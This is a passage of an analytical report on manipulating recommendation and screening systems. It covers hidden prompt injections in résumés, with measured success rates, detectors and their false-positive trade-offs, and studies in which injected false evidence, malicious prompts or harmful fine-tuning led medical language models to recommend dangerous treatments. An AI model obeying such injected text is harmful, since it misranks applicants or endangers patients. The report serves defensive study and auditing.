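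Comparing success rates instead of totals doesn't solve this. The first clinic's rate stays at about 60%, while the second's stays at 40% because no new patients go there. Feedback loops therefore tend to preserve underestimates. If the second clinic had been overrated, the results of patients sent there would soon have lowered its rate and corrected the mistake.

If the recommender had sent ten of every hundred patients to the second clinic, that clinic's record after ten months would have been about 62 good reports out of 105, or 59%. Reserving a small random share of recommendations in this way tests for a loop and partly corrects it. In medicine, this is acceptable only between options that clinicians consider equally suitable. An operator can also simulate several rounds of recommending and retraining with invented items of known quality. If the leading items' share grows steadily even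 though they are no better than the others, that indicates a loop.

### How far a list moves when little has changed

Two measures are common for comparing the top k items of two lists:

top-k overlap = items in both lists ÷ k

Jaccard overlap = items in both lists ÷ items in at least one list

Two lists of five that share three items contain seven different items in all, so their top-k overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, and their Jaccard overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. For lists of equal length, *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) gives the conversion as Jaccard = overlap ÷ (2 − overlap). A buyer should check which measure a vendor uses, because top-k overlap is higher than Jaccard overlap unless the lists are identical or share no items.

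In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh et al. (2022) measured how much a single record affects recommendations. They trained four models that predict a user's next choice, deleted one randomly chosen interaction and retrained the models with every other source of randomness fixed. The datasets contained between about 134,000 and 1.3 million interactions, yet the deletion changed the ranked lists of all users. Accuracy hardly changed. In one model, the true next item was among the top ten in 89.76% of cases before the deletion and 89.68% after it.

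A small change can spread this far because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Deleting an early interaction therefore altered the lists more than deleting a late one. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the true next item highly, so the order of the other items can change almost freely.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Oh and colleagues mainly report rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that is meant to give more weight to the top of the list. Most scores were between 0.75 and 0.95. They say two randomly shuffled lists would score about 0.5, but with the weighting they recommend, shuffled lists of several thousand items would score close to 0. Their figures therefore probably include many changes far down the list, which users never see. They also report similar drops in the Jaccard overlap of the top ten, with the largest drops among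 users for whom the model was already least accurate.

Newer studies also find large changes at the top. Qiu and colleagues trained the same drug model on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that set its starting values. The versions performed almost equally well on the standard test, but their top-ten lists shared only about two items. Across 13 publicly released systems, 78% of the top-ten lists of molecules for the same protein had nothing in common. No seed produced clearly more hits than the others, so the lists may have contained different good candidates. A laboratory can tolerate this, but in hiring, the choice of seed could determine whether an applicant is accepted or rejected.

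Language models add further causes of instability, including sensitivity to the order in which items are listed. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three models the same films or books in 20 different orders. With 25 films, a small Llama model ranked about 82% of pairs the same way from one run to the next. One correction method raised the share of lists with a relevant film in the top five from 56% to 59%, but cut the agreement on pairs to about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another raised the agreement to 91% but required running the model 25 times per list. In hiring, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found, in *Can AI Judge You?*, that the order of two résumés affected which one a model chose. Scoring each résumé separately avoids this particular problem.

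Rewording a question can change a model's recommendations more than chance variation does. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend business software and other products. Repeating the same question gave a Jaccard overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 between the brands recommended. Changing only the wording, such as from "best" to "top", reduced the overlap to 0.29, and letting the models reason for longer made no real difference. The two language models that extracted the brands from the answers often disagreed, which may have lowered all these figures but is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

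Changing the model also changes the rankings. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) reports a rank overlap of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.43 between different models. For financial utilities, the rankings from different models barely overlapped.

Retraining the whole system a few times shows which individual decisions change from one version to the next. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a loan applicant has grounds to object if one version would refuse the loan and an equally accurate one would grant it. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) suggests that organisations store a few equally accurate models and measure how often they disagree about each person. An employer with five versions could shortlist candidates whom all five select, and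 ask a recruiter to read the applications of those whom only two or three select.

### Why surviving errors is easier than surviving an attack

Sparse data lets an attacker use fewer fake accounts, and the other weaknesses can also make manipulation easier. If a system is trained to predict a stand-in for illness, such as cost, a clinic can improve its patients' chances of being selected by ordering more tests, even if they are no sicker. A burst of fake interest can look like a change in demand, and a system that retrains every night will learn from it by morning. If a list already changes after every retraining, an item that an attacker has moved up will not stand out.

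Feedback loops can make the effects of a brief attack permanent. In the clinic example, two fake good reports at the start would have put the second clinic ahead, four to three. It would then have received all the patients, and their genuine reports would have kept it in first place even if the two fakes had been deleted a month later.

A vendor may answer such concerns by showing that its system tolerates random errors. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues define robustness more strictly. A recommender is robust if

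| performance with clean training data − performance with altered training data | ≤ ε

for *every* alteration up to a stated size, where ε is the largest acceptable difference. Random tests try only some of the alterations. If changing one particular record in 10,000 would do serious damage, a test of 100 random changes has about a 1% chance of including it, whereas an attacker looks for that record. The definition also concerns performance, so a system whose accuracy stays the same while its lists change could still satisfy it.

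Oh and colleagues compared random changes with chosen ones. Their method, CASPER, links each interaction to the next one by the same user and the next one with the same item. It then alters the interaction with the most others downstream of it. The table gives the rank-biased overlap after replacing the item in a single interaction, in a dataset of visits to 5,597 places:

| Model | Random replacement | Most damaging CASPER replacement |
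|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| TiSASRec | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| JODIE | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| LatentCross | 0.95 | 0.52 |

These figures show that a random test can rank models' stability incorrectly. LSTM, which uses only each user's latest 50 interactions, was the least stable model under random changes, but a chosen change made it barely less stable. LatentCross was the most stable under random changes and, by a small margin, the least stable under chosen ones. The figures don't show how easily an outsider could promote a chosen item, because CASPER needs access to the training data and only disrupts recommendation lists.

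## Hiring: hidden text, résumé ranking and the cost of false accusations

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. In hiring, researchers can also count real attempts by using software to search résumés for text that a recruiter wouldn't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ and found that about 1% contained hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening software.

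### Counting hidden text

hireEZ's own matching product supplied 83,277 of the résumés, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant-tracking systems that employers use, and went back to July 2019.

The researchers built two detectors. The rule-based one looks for text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly the same colour as the background, or so faint that it leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then judges whether each suspicious passage is deliberate. The image-based one gives a model pictures of the pages along with the text extracted from the file, and the model looks for text that is missing from the pictures. The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand:

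| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Deliberate hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They estimate from these checks that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% for the image-based one. But the image-based detector cost 134 times as much per résumé, so they used the rule-based one for the full count, where it flagged 2,030 résumés.

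Zhang and colleagues call the resulting 1% a lower bound because the detector misses some hidden text. It also raises false alarms, and subtracting those leaves about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés. The true share is therefore unlikely to be much below 1% and could be several times higher.

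Few of these applicants hid commands for a language model. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, the hidden text contained only data, most often a list of skills and sometimes the job requirements copied word for word. About 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of all those examined, contained hidden commands. Some of the hidden skill lists date from 2019, when they were probably aimed at ordinary keyword searches. The researchers found none of the machine-optimised gibberish that many laboratory attacks use.

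Accounts of the trend seem to conflict. In an article for Duke University, where some of the researchers work, Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, writes that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the share of flagged résumés in hireEZ's matching product fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true if "numbers" means a count of résumés:

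flagged résumés = share flagged × all résumés

If the count rose sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Zhang and colleagues report that the count grew as the share fell, although they don't say by what multiple. On this reading, the count rose sevenfold because hireEZ had more résumés, not because applicants became more likely to cheat. In the longer series from the tracking systems, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The count is useful for planning how recruiters will handle flagged files, but the share is a better guide to how applicants behave.

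### What one sentence can gain

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text worked, to avoid interfering with real applications. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used invented applicants to measure the effect. They asked two models to rank ten résumés for one IT support job, then added a sentence to one résumé and asked again. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to rank the candidate first, without adding any qualifications.

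In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In a mixed pool, five had ten years and five had five. The average gains were:

| Model | Added sentence | Gain among equals | Gain for a weaker candidate in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 places | 3.0 places |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 places | 6.5 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 places | None |
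| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 places | 2.6 places |

An average gain of four places is close to the maximum among equal candidates, since the average starting rank is 5.5 and a candidate who always finished first would gain 4.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the altered résumé finished at an average rank of about 1.3. The smallest positive gain, 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini, is less trustworthy. That model moved the praised résumé up in only 7.4% of trials, so those moves would have to average more than eight places to produce the gain.

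Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, but this seems to understate their results for DeepSeek-V3.2. The average rank of five weaker candidates in a pool of ten can't be worse than 8, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the one with the added instruction at 1.5 or better on average, above almost everyone with twice the experience.

The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and ten equal candidates, few résumés still moved up once eight or more contained it. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose N candidates are equally good, k of them add the sentence, and the model ranks all k above the rest:

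average gain for those who add it = (N − k) ÷ 2

average loss for those who don't = k ÷ 2

If one candidate in ten adds the sentence, that candidate gains 4.5 places and the others lose half a place each. If eight add it, they gain only one place each, while the two honest candidates drop four places each. If all ten add it, nobody gains. As more candidates add the sentence, their gains shrink while honest candidates' losses grow. This saturation doesn't show that the model has learned to resist the manipulation, and an employer who measured only the cheats' gains would wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

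About 1% of résumés contain hidden text, so real hiring is far from saturation. In random batches of ten, about one batch in ten would contain a manipulated résumé, but only about one in 230 would contain two or more. An applicant who cheats in a small batch will usually be the only one doing so.

These experiments give good evidence that the added sentences affect rankings, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in real hiring. They cover one job, use years of experience as the only measure of quality, and put all ten résumés into the same prompt. The models also received every added sentence as plain text. In a real system, software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education first, and may discard a stray command. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is one reason applicants prefer to hide skills rather than commands.

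### Four kinds of hidden text and two defences

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more kinds of hidden text on real LinkedIn profiles and vacancies. A model graded each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the grade rose. The researchers hid orders, invented work experience, keywords from the vacancy, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. The table gives success rates for four of the twelve model settings they tested:

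| Model | Order | Invented experience | Keywords | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

The false notice usually worked best, perhaps because it changes the requirements rather than the description of the candidate. But it also included instructions to treat everybody as a strong match, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the requirements. Hidden keywords worked worst in most settings, although real applicants mostly hide lists of skills. Keywords may work better in a system that counts them before any language model reads the résumé.

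How long a model reasons before answering may matter to an employer as much as which model it is. GPT-5 mini was manipulated almost every time with minimal reasoning, but much less often with more reasoning. The near-identical rates in the last row are suspicious. If a keyword list works as well as an instruction, the model may be reacting to the extra text itself. A comparison with harmless text of the same length would test this.

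It is often hard to tell whether a higher grade is a mistake. Three people with hiring experience graded 61 of the pairs, and all three gave the same grade in only 20 cases. In 19 of those, the grade was unsuitable. The models graded 5.3% of these candidates as a match without an attack and 42.2% with one.

Mu and colleagues also tried two defences. One was a line in the prompt that told the model to reject anybody who tried to cheat. The other was extra training on general texts with unrelated instructions inserted, which taught the model to point out instructions that didn't belong. Both also made it stricter with candidates who had done nothing wrong:

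| Defence | Average attack success | Honest candidates graded as a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Suppose these rates held for 10,000 applicants, 100 of whom had hidden text in their résumés. Using both defences would stop about 26 successful attacks, but about 1,900 honest applicants would no longer count as a match. Attacks may succeed less often partly because the model grades all applicants more strictly. An employer could accept lower grades to get more matches, but would then have to check whether the attacks succeed again at the new cutoff.

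### ResumeShield and its simulated screener

The independent researcher Jay Barach designed a defence that removes suspicious text before the model reads it (*ResumeShield*, 2026). Its three filters discard text that a browser wouldn't display, normalise disguised characters and delete phrases that look like instructions. A further step puts the résumé between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data.

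He tested it on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with hidden or visible instructions. All 72 attacks succeeded without a defence. Deleting suspicious phrases alone left 61.1% of them effective, discarding undisplayed text alone left 33.3%, and all three filters together left 16.7%, or 12 of the 72. Using the markers to separate data from instructions stopped all 72, even without the filters.

Barach tested a short program instead of a language model, so the zero is not evidence of how real models would behave. The program obeys any instruction it recognises outside the markers and never obeys one inside them, so separation had to succeed. Barach acknowledges that a real model will respect such markers only partly, but argues that separation should still work better than filtering. That advantage also follows from the program's rules, so only a test with real models could confirm it.

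The filters' result depends more on the wording of the attacks than on that assumption. Barach wrote half of them to avoid the phrases his software looks for. The software also can't yet process PDF files, the format in which Zhang and colleagues found the hidden text at hireEZ.

His detector, which runs separately from the filters, found 68 of the 72 attacks (94.4%). The four it missed were all reworded instructions in visible text. An applicant can avoid the search for known phrases by rewording an instruction, but hiding the reworded text makes it detectable again. This is a useful limit on instructions, but it doesn't stop an applicant from inventing a qualification in visible text.

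### How many of those flagged are innocent

A detector that finds 94.4% of injected résumés can still accuse many innocent people, because honest applicants are so much more numerous. Among 10,000 applications with 1% injected, it would flag about 94 of the 100 injectors. If it also flagged 0.5% of the other 9,900, that would add about 50 innocent applicants. The general formula is

share of those flagged who are innocent = (1 − p) · f ÷ (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

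where p is the share of applicants who inject, d the share of injectors the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of innocent applicants it flags. Here the result is 50 ÷ 144, or about a third. It depends heavily on f:

| False-positive rate | Injectors flagged | Innocent applicants flagged | Share innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 94 | 50 | 34% |
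| 2% | 94 | 198 | 68% |
| 9% | 94 | 891 | 90% |

The 0.5% rate is an assumption. Barach's detector flagged none of the 32 clean documents, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 9% would also flag none about one time in twenty. hireEZ's data gives a better idea of what rate is achievable. By the researchers' estimates, the rule-based detector flagged only about 0.2% of the résumés without deliberate hidden text. Even so, 14% of its flags were wrong.

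General-purpose detectors did much worse on the same résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three on 10,000 files, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptArmor found only seven of the 100 and PromptGuard five, mainly because they look for commands and most of the hidden text contained none. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants, so a vendor's detection rate is of little use without the false-positive rate on ordinary résumés.

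Requiring both hireEZ detectors to agree would avoid most false accusations, since all 100 résumés in the sample that both flagged contained deliberate hidden text. But it would miss about 29% of the cases that at least one detector correctly found. An employer needs much better evidence to reject an applicant than to ignore hidden text. A single weak signal is enough to ignore the text, because an honest applicant loses nothing if the software skips a stray watermark.

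### Accidental hidden text and the right to answer

A résumé can contain hidden text without the applicant intending to cheat. The rule-based detector's false alarms included decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. The image-based detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

An applicant whose résumé is correctly flagged may not have known about the hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the hireEZ researchers, told Kingery that some people may have used templates that already contained it. The manual reviewers couldn't tell, because they judged intent from the text and never spoke to the applicants. The table above may therefore undercount innocent people.

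Employers don't always give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Sada El-Balad's *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف* describes how the company Zerolook tested about a fifth of some 350 résumés for two engineering posts and found one with a prompt injection. The applicant had relevant experience, but Zerolook rejected the application and barred the person from applying again. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* recounts how the head of the captioning company InnoCaption found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. An order to the software is relevant evidence about a candidate for a compliance job only if the candidate deliberately put it there.

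An applicant can answer an accusation only if she hears about it. A recruiter could send her the hidden passage with an image of the page, ask how it got there, and let her submit a clean file by a stated date. Meanwhile, the software can score the visible text so that she stays in consideration. If reviewing a flag takes ten minutes, the 144 flags in the example would take 24 hours, which is modest for 10,000 applications and much less time than reading them all.

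The penalty should also depend on what the hidden text contains. An applicant should get a warning at most for listing skills that she can demonstrate in an interview, but should be rejected for claiming a licence that she doesn't hold. Barring somebody from all future applications is hard to justify from the file alone.

### When models prefer their own writing

Some applicants may gain an advantage without hiding or inventing anything. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) presents evidence that language models used to evaluate candidates can favour résumés they generated themselves over equivalent ones written by people or other models. An applicant who asks a chatbot to improve a truthful résumé may therefore benefit if it uses the same model as the employer, though this is gaming only if she chose the model for that reason.

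Saturation applies here as well. As more applicants use the employer's model to write their résumés, the others fall further in the ranking. Those others may have paid a human adviser, used a cheaper chatbot or written their own résumés. A detector won't help them, because the résumés written with the employer's model contain nothing for it to detect.

An employer can test for self-preference by adapting Chen and Xiao's test of presentation. Several models reword each résumé without changing the facts, and the screening model scores every version. If it gives a higher score only to its own version, that points to self-preference, especially if recruiters who don't know which version is which see no difference. Higher scores for reworded versions in general could mean that they are clearer. Switching to another screening model may not solve the problem, because it may just favour different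 applicants.

### Fake job advertisements

Job advertisements can deceive jobseekers too. A job recommender matches people to vacancies using the advertisement's text, so it will rate a fraudster's copy of a genuine advertisement as nearly as relevant as the original. The fraudster doesn't need to hide text or know how the model works, and may be seeking application fees, identity documents or bank details.

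Behavioural data can make a recommender more likely to promote fake vacancies. In an invented example, a genuine vacancy gets 40 applications from 1,000 views, and a fake copy that promises twice the salary gets 90 from as many views. A recommender trained to predict applications will rank the copy higher and show it to more people. Data showing that nobody is ever hired through the copy would expose it, but that data arrives late or not at all. Real employers who advertise posts they don't plan to fill benefit from the same weakness.

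Job boards therefore have to verify who is advertising before they index a vacancy, for example by contacting the employer through an address that the advertiser didn't supply. To test the ranking, an operator can add altered versions of genuine vacancies to a private copy of the system and count how many jobseekers would receive them. The test should also include any assistant that applies for jobs on a user's behalf, because it may hand over personal data before the user has seen the advertisement.

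### What hiring law tests

US rules on hiring software focus on discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated screening tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates

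impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity. A tool that ranked every résumé with injected text first could still get a ratio of 1 for every group, provided the applicants who submitted those résumés were spread evenly across the groups.

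California's civil-rights rules on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to these systems, make evidence of bias testing relevant to an employer's defense, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Neither California's rules nor New York's requires a test against hidden text, but the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation. California's record-keeping requirement could help an applicant contest a flag for hidden text if the employer keeps the passage that triggered it.

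The most prominent lawsuit also concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected more than 100 of his applications. He alleges that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, including the argument that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

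On 22 June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to dismiss the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California law and the federal disability law can proceed, including the allegation that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that applicants outside California can rely on California law at this stage because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools there.

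The court has not decided whether the software discriminated. Workday told ITPro that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Still, a vendor can't assume that only the employer will have to answer for a rejection, and the same could apply to rejections by an injection detector.

An ordinary bias audit might not reveal unequal treatment by such a detector. In hireEZ's matching data, the rule-based detector flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia and 1.01% in North America. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into the difference, which may reflect different job markets or habits. If an employer rejected everyone the detector flagged, an auditor would compare pass rates of 98.7% and 99.0% and get an impact ratio of 0.997, even though applicants in Asia were 28% more likely to be flagged. To judge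 whether the accusations are fair, an auditor has to compare the flag rates and check how many flags in each group are false.

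## Health: manipulated treatment advice and clinical alerts

Job applicants manipulate hiring software from outside, but in the best-documented case of manipulation in health care, the vendor itself let a drug company help design the software's advice to doctors.

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied free electronic health records to tens of thousands of US doctors and other providers. Drug companies paid it to create clinical decision support alerts, which appear while a doctor has a patient's record open and suggest a test, a form or a treatment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions. The department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* names the opioid maker as Purdue.

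### How marketing staff shaped an alert

Purdue and Practice Fusion first discussed an alert that would help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. They dropped that idea and built an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which were more dangerous than immediate-release ones and more profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700 for the alert.

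Purdue's marketing staff reviewed drafts of the alert and asked for extended-release opioids to appear among the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change. The alert went live in July 2016. It first prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. If a patient scored 4 or more twice within three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer pain questionnaire. Finally, it asked for a treatment plan and offered nine options, including opioid therapy, either "short-acting" or "long-acting/extended release".

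The menu was in alphabetical order and named no brand. The manipulation lay in which options it contained and which patients triggered it:

| Medical advice at the time | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Start with immediate-release opioids (national guideline) | Listed extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| Prefer treatments without opioids for chronic pain (national guideline) | Listed opioids on an equal footing with the alternatives |
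| Reserve the drug for severe pain that other treatments cannot control (the drug's own label) | Offered it to patients with less than severe pain, whether or not they had tried anything else |

Staff at both companies read the March 2016 guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention while they were designing the alert.

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 providers. It stayed in use until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. Purdue did not need to influence many decisions to make a profit. The forecast of 2,777 extra patients equals one for every 35 of those providers, so even a doctor who kept careful records would probably not have noticed a change.

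It is uncertain how much harm the alert did. Providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but doctors who treat more pain would also have triggered it more often. Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that prescriptions were shifting towards extended-release drugs. It also reported that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients who took them, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. That figure is weak evidence about the drugs, since doctors tend to give them to patients in worse pain. Neither company withdrew the alert in response.

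### The settlement and what a test would have missed

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides this into a criminal fine of $25.4 million, the forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company deceptively obtained certification for its software. The civil claims remain allegations, except for the conduct Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

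The criminal fine was about 26 times what Purdue had agreed to pay. Counting only those two sums, a vendor that put its chance of being fined below about 4% would have expected to profit. Practice Fusion had some reason to think a fine was unlikely, because outsiders could not see who had influenced the menu. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company did not disclose the arrangement even after prosecutors had begun formal legal process and asked for documents about the opioid maker.

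A security test designed to detect outside attacks would have found nothing wrong, because the people who changed the alert were authorised to do so and nobody created a fake account, hid text or broke into the software. The system would also have passed a stability test, since identical patients got the same menu. The contract looked harmless too, because it committed the companies to national guidelines and ruled out encouraging the use of Purdue's products.

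A hospital could have found the problem by checking the alert's content. A tester could have entered a fictional patient who had never taken opioids and had reported moderate pain from two unrelated sprains, then asked an independent pain specialist to compare the alert's menu with the guideline. The hospital could also have asked who paid for each alert and who requested each change to its wording.

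Checking the effect on prescriptions is harder but possible if clinics switch on an alert at different times:

effect = change in prescribing at clinics with the alert − change at clinics without it

Suppose the share of pain patients on extended-release opioids rises from 2.0% to 2.6% at clinics with the alert and from 2.1% to 2.2% at the others. The alert's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 percentage points. A single clinic could not reliably detect a change of one patient per 35 providers with this comparison, but an insurer or the vendor might have enough data.

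Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020. In April 2026, a federal court ordered it to pay over $5 billion for a much wider range of conduct that included the payments to a health-records platform, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

### False evidence slipped into a medical chat

Someone can change the medical advice a language model gives without redesigning an alert. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot about treatment. They tried to make the model recommend something useless or dangerous, such as red ginseng for diabetes, the opioid oxycodone for a headache, or thalidomide, which is known to cause birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

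Each conversation had six turns. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. In some scenarios the text used details of the patient's case to make the bad treatment sound reasonable. In others it cited invented guidelines or research reviews. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the treatment at the fourth turn. The researchers ran each scenario on three small commercial models, three times with the added text and three times without it, which gave 108 conversations of each kind.

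The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the conversations without an attack (3.7%). Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed every time, while Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36 conversations. The breakdown by type of scenario includes only one of the four failures without an attack, so the true rate without an attack may be nearer 1%. The counts by level of harm also differ between the paper's methods and results sections, so the overall figures are the most useful.

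The bad advice was still there at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). Not all of this was due to the attack, since in the opioid scenarios inappropriate advice also appeared at that turn in 28% of conversations without an attack, compared with 50% of attacked ones.

In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with three flagship models of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None recommended it in the 15 runs without an attack. Claude 3 Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, but the later attack was a refined version, so the difference doesn't mean the newer Claude model was easier to manipulate. The follow-up also covers only one scenario.

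These failure rates are so high partly because of what the attacker could do. In the follow-up, malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, rewrote messages before they reached the model. An attacker with that much control could often change the displayed answer instead, whatever the model had written. The study therefore measures what happens after a breach, which is one factor in the overall risk:

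risk from the attack = chance of a breach × chance that the model then gives unsafe advice × chance that the patient follows it

If an attacker intercepted one conversation in 1,000, about 94 of every 100,000 conversations like those in the study would contain unsafe advice as a result. At the 3.7% rate, the model would also give unsafe advice in about 3,700 of the remaining conversations, or about 1,000 if the true rate is 1%. Ordinary mistakes would be far more common than successful attacks, although an attacker can choose the most dangerous advice.

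Lee and colleagues argue that the same kind of attack could be delivered through a web page or a patient's document, without control of the browser. That is plausible, but the success rate might be lower because the false evidence would not be in the patient's own message. An operator whose assistant reads referral letters should test this by putting the false evidence in a letter and measuring how often the attack succeeds.

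### Poisoned training and hostile instructions

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, looked at attackers who control the model's instructions or its training. They used patient notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records, and tried to make models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. One method put malicious instructions in the prompt. The other fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on notes paired with harmful answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation:

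| Recommendation | Ordinary model | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on good answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Some of the increase in MRI recommendations came from the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on good answers raised them from 29.9% to 45.5%, so the harmful answers account for about 52 points of the 67-point rise.

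A malicious prompt is the closest modern equivalent of the Practice Fusion alert. Vendors normally write a clinical assistant's instructions, and doctors don't see them. A sentence favouring a sponsor's drug would be cheaper to add than a redesigned menu and easier to remove before an inspection. Better models offer no obvious protection, because they are supposed to follow the vendor's instructions. Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama 2 models. PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, was less susceptible than most, but mainly because it was bad at following instructions.

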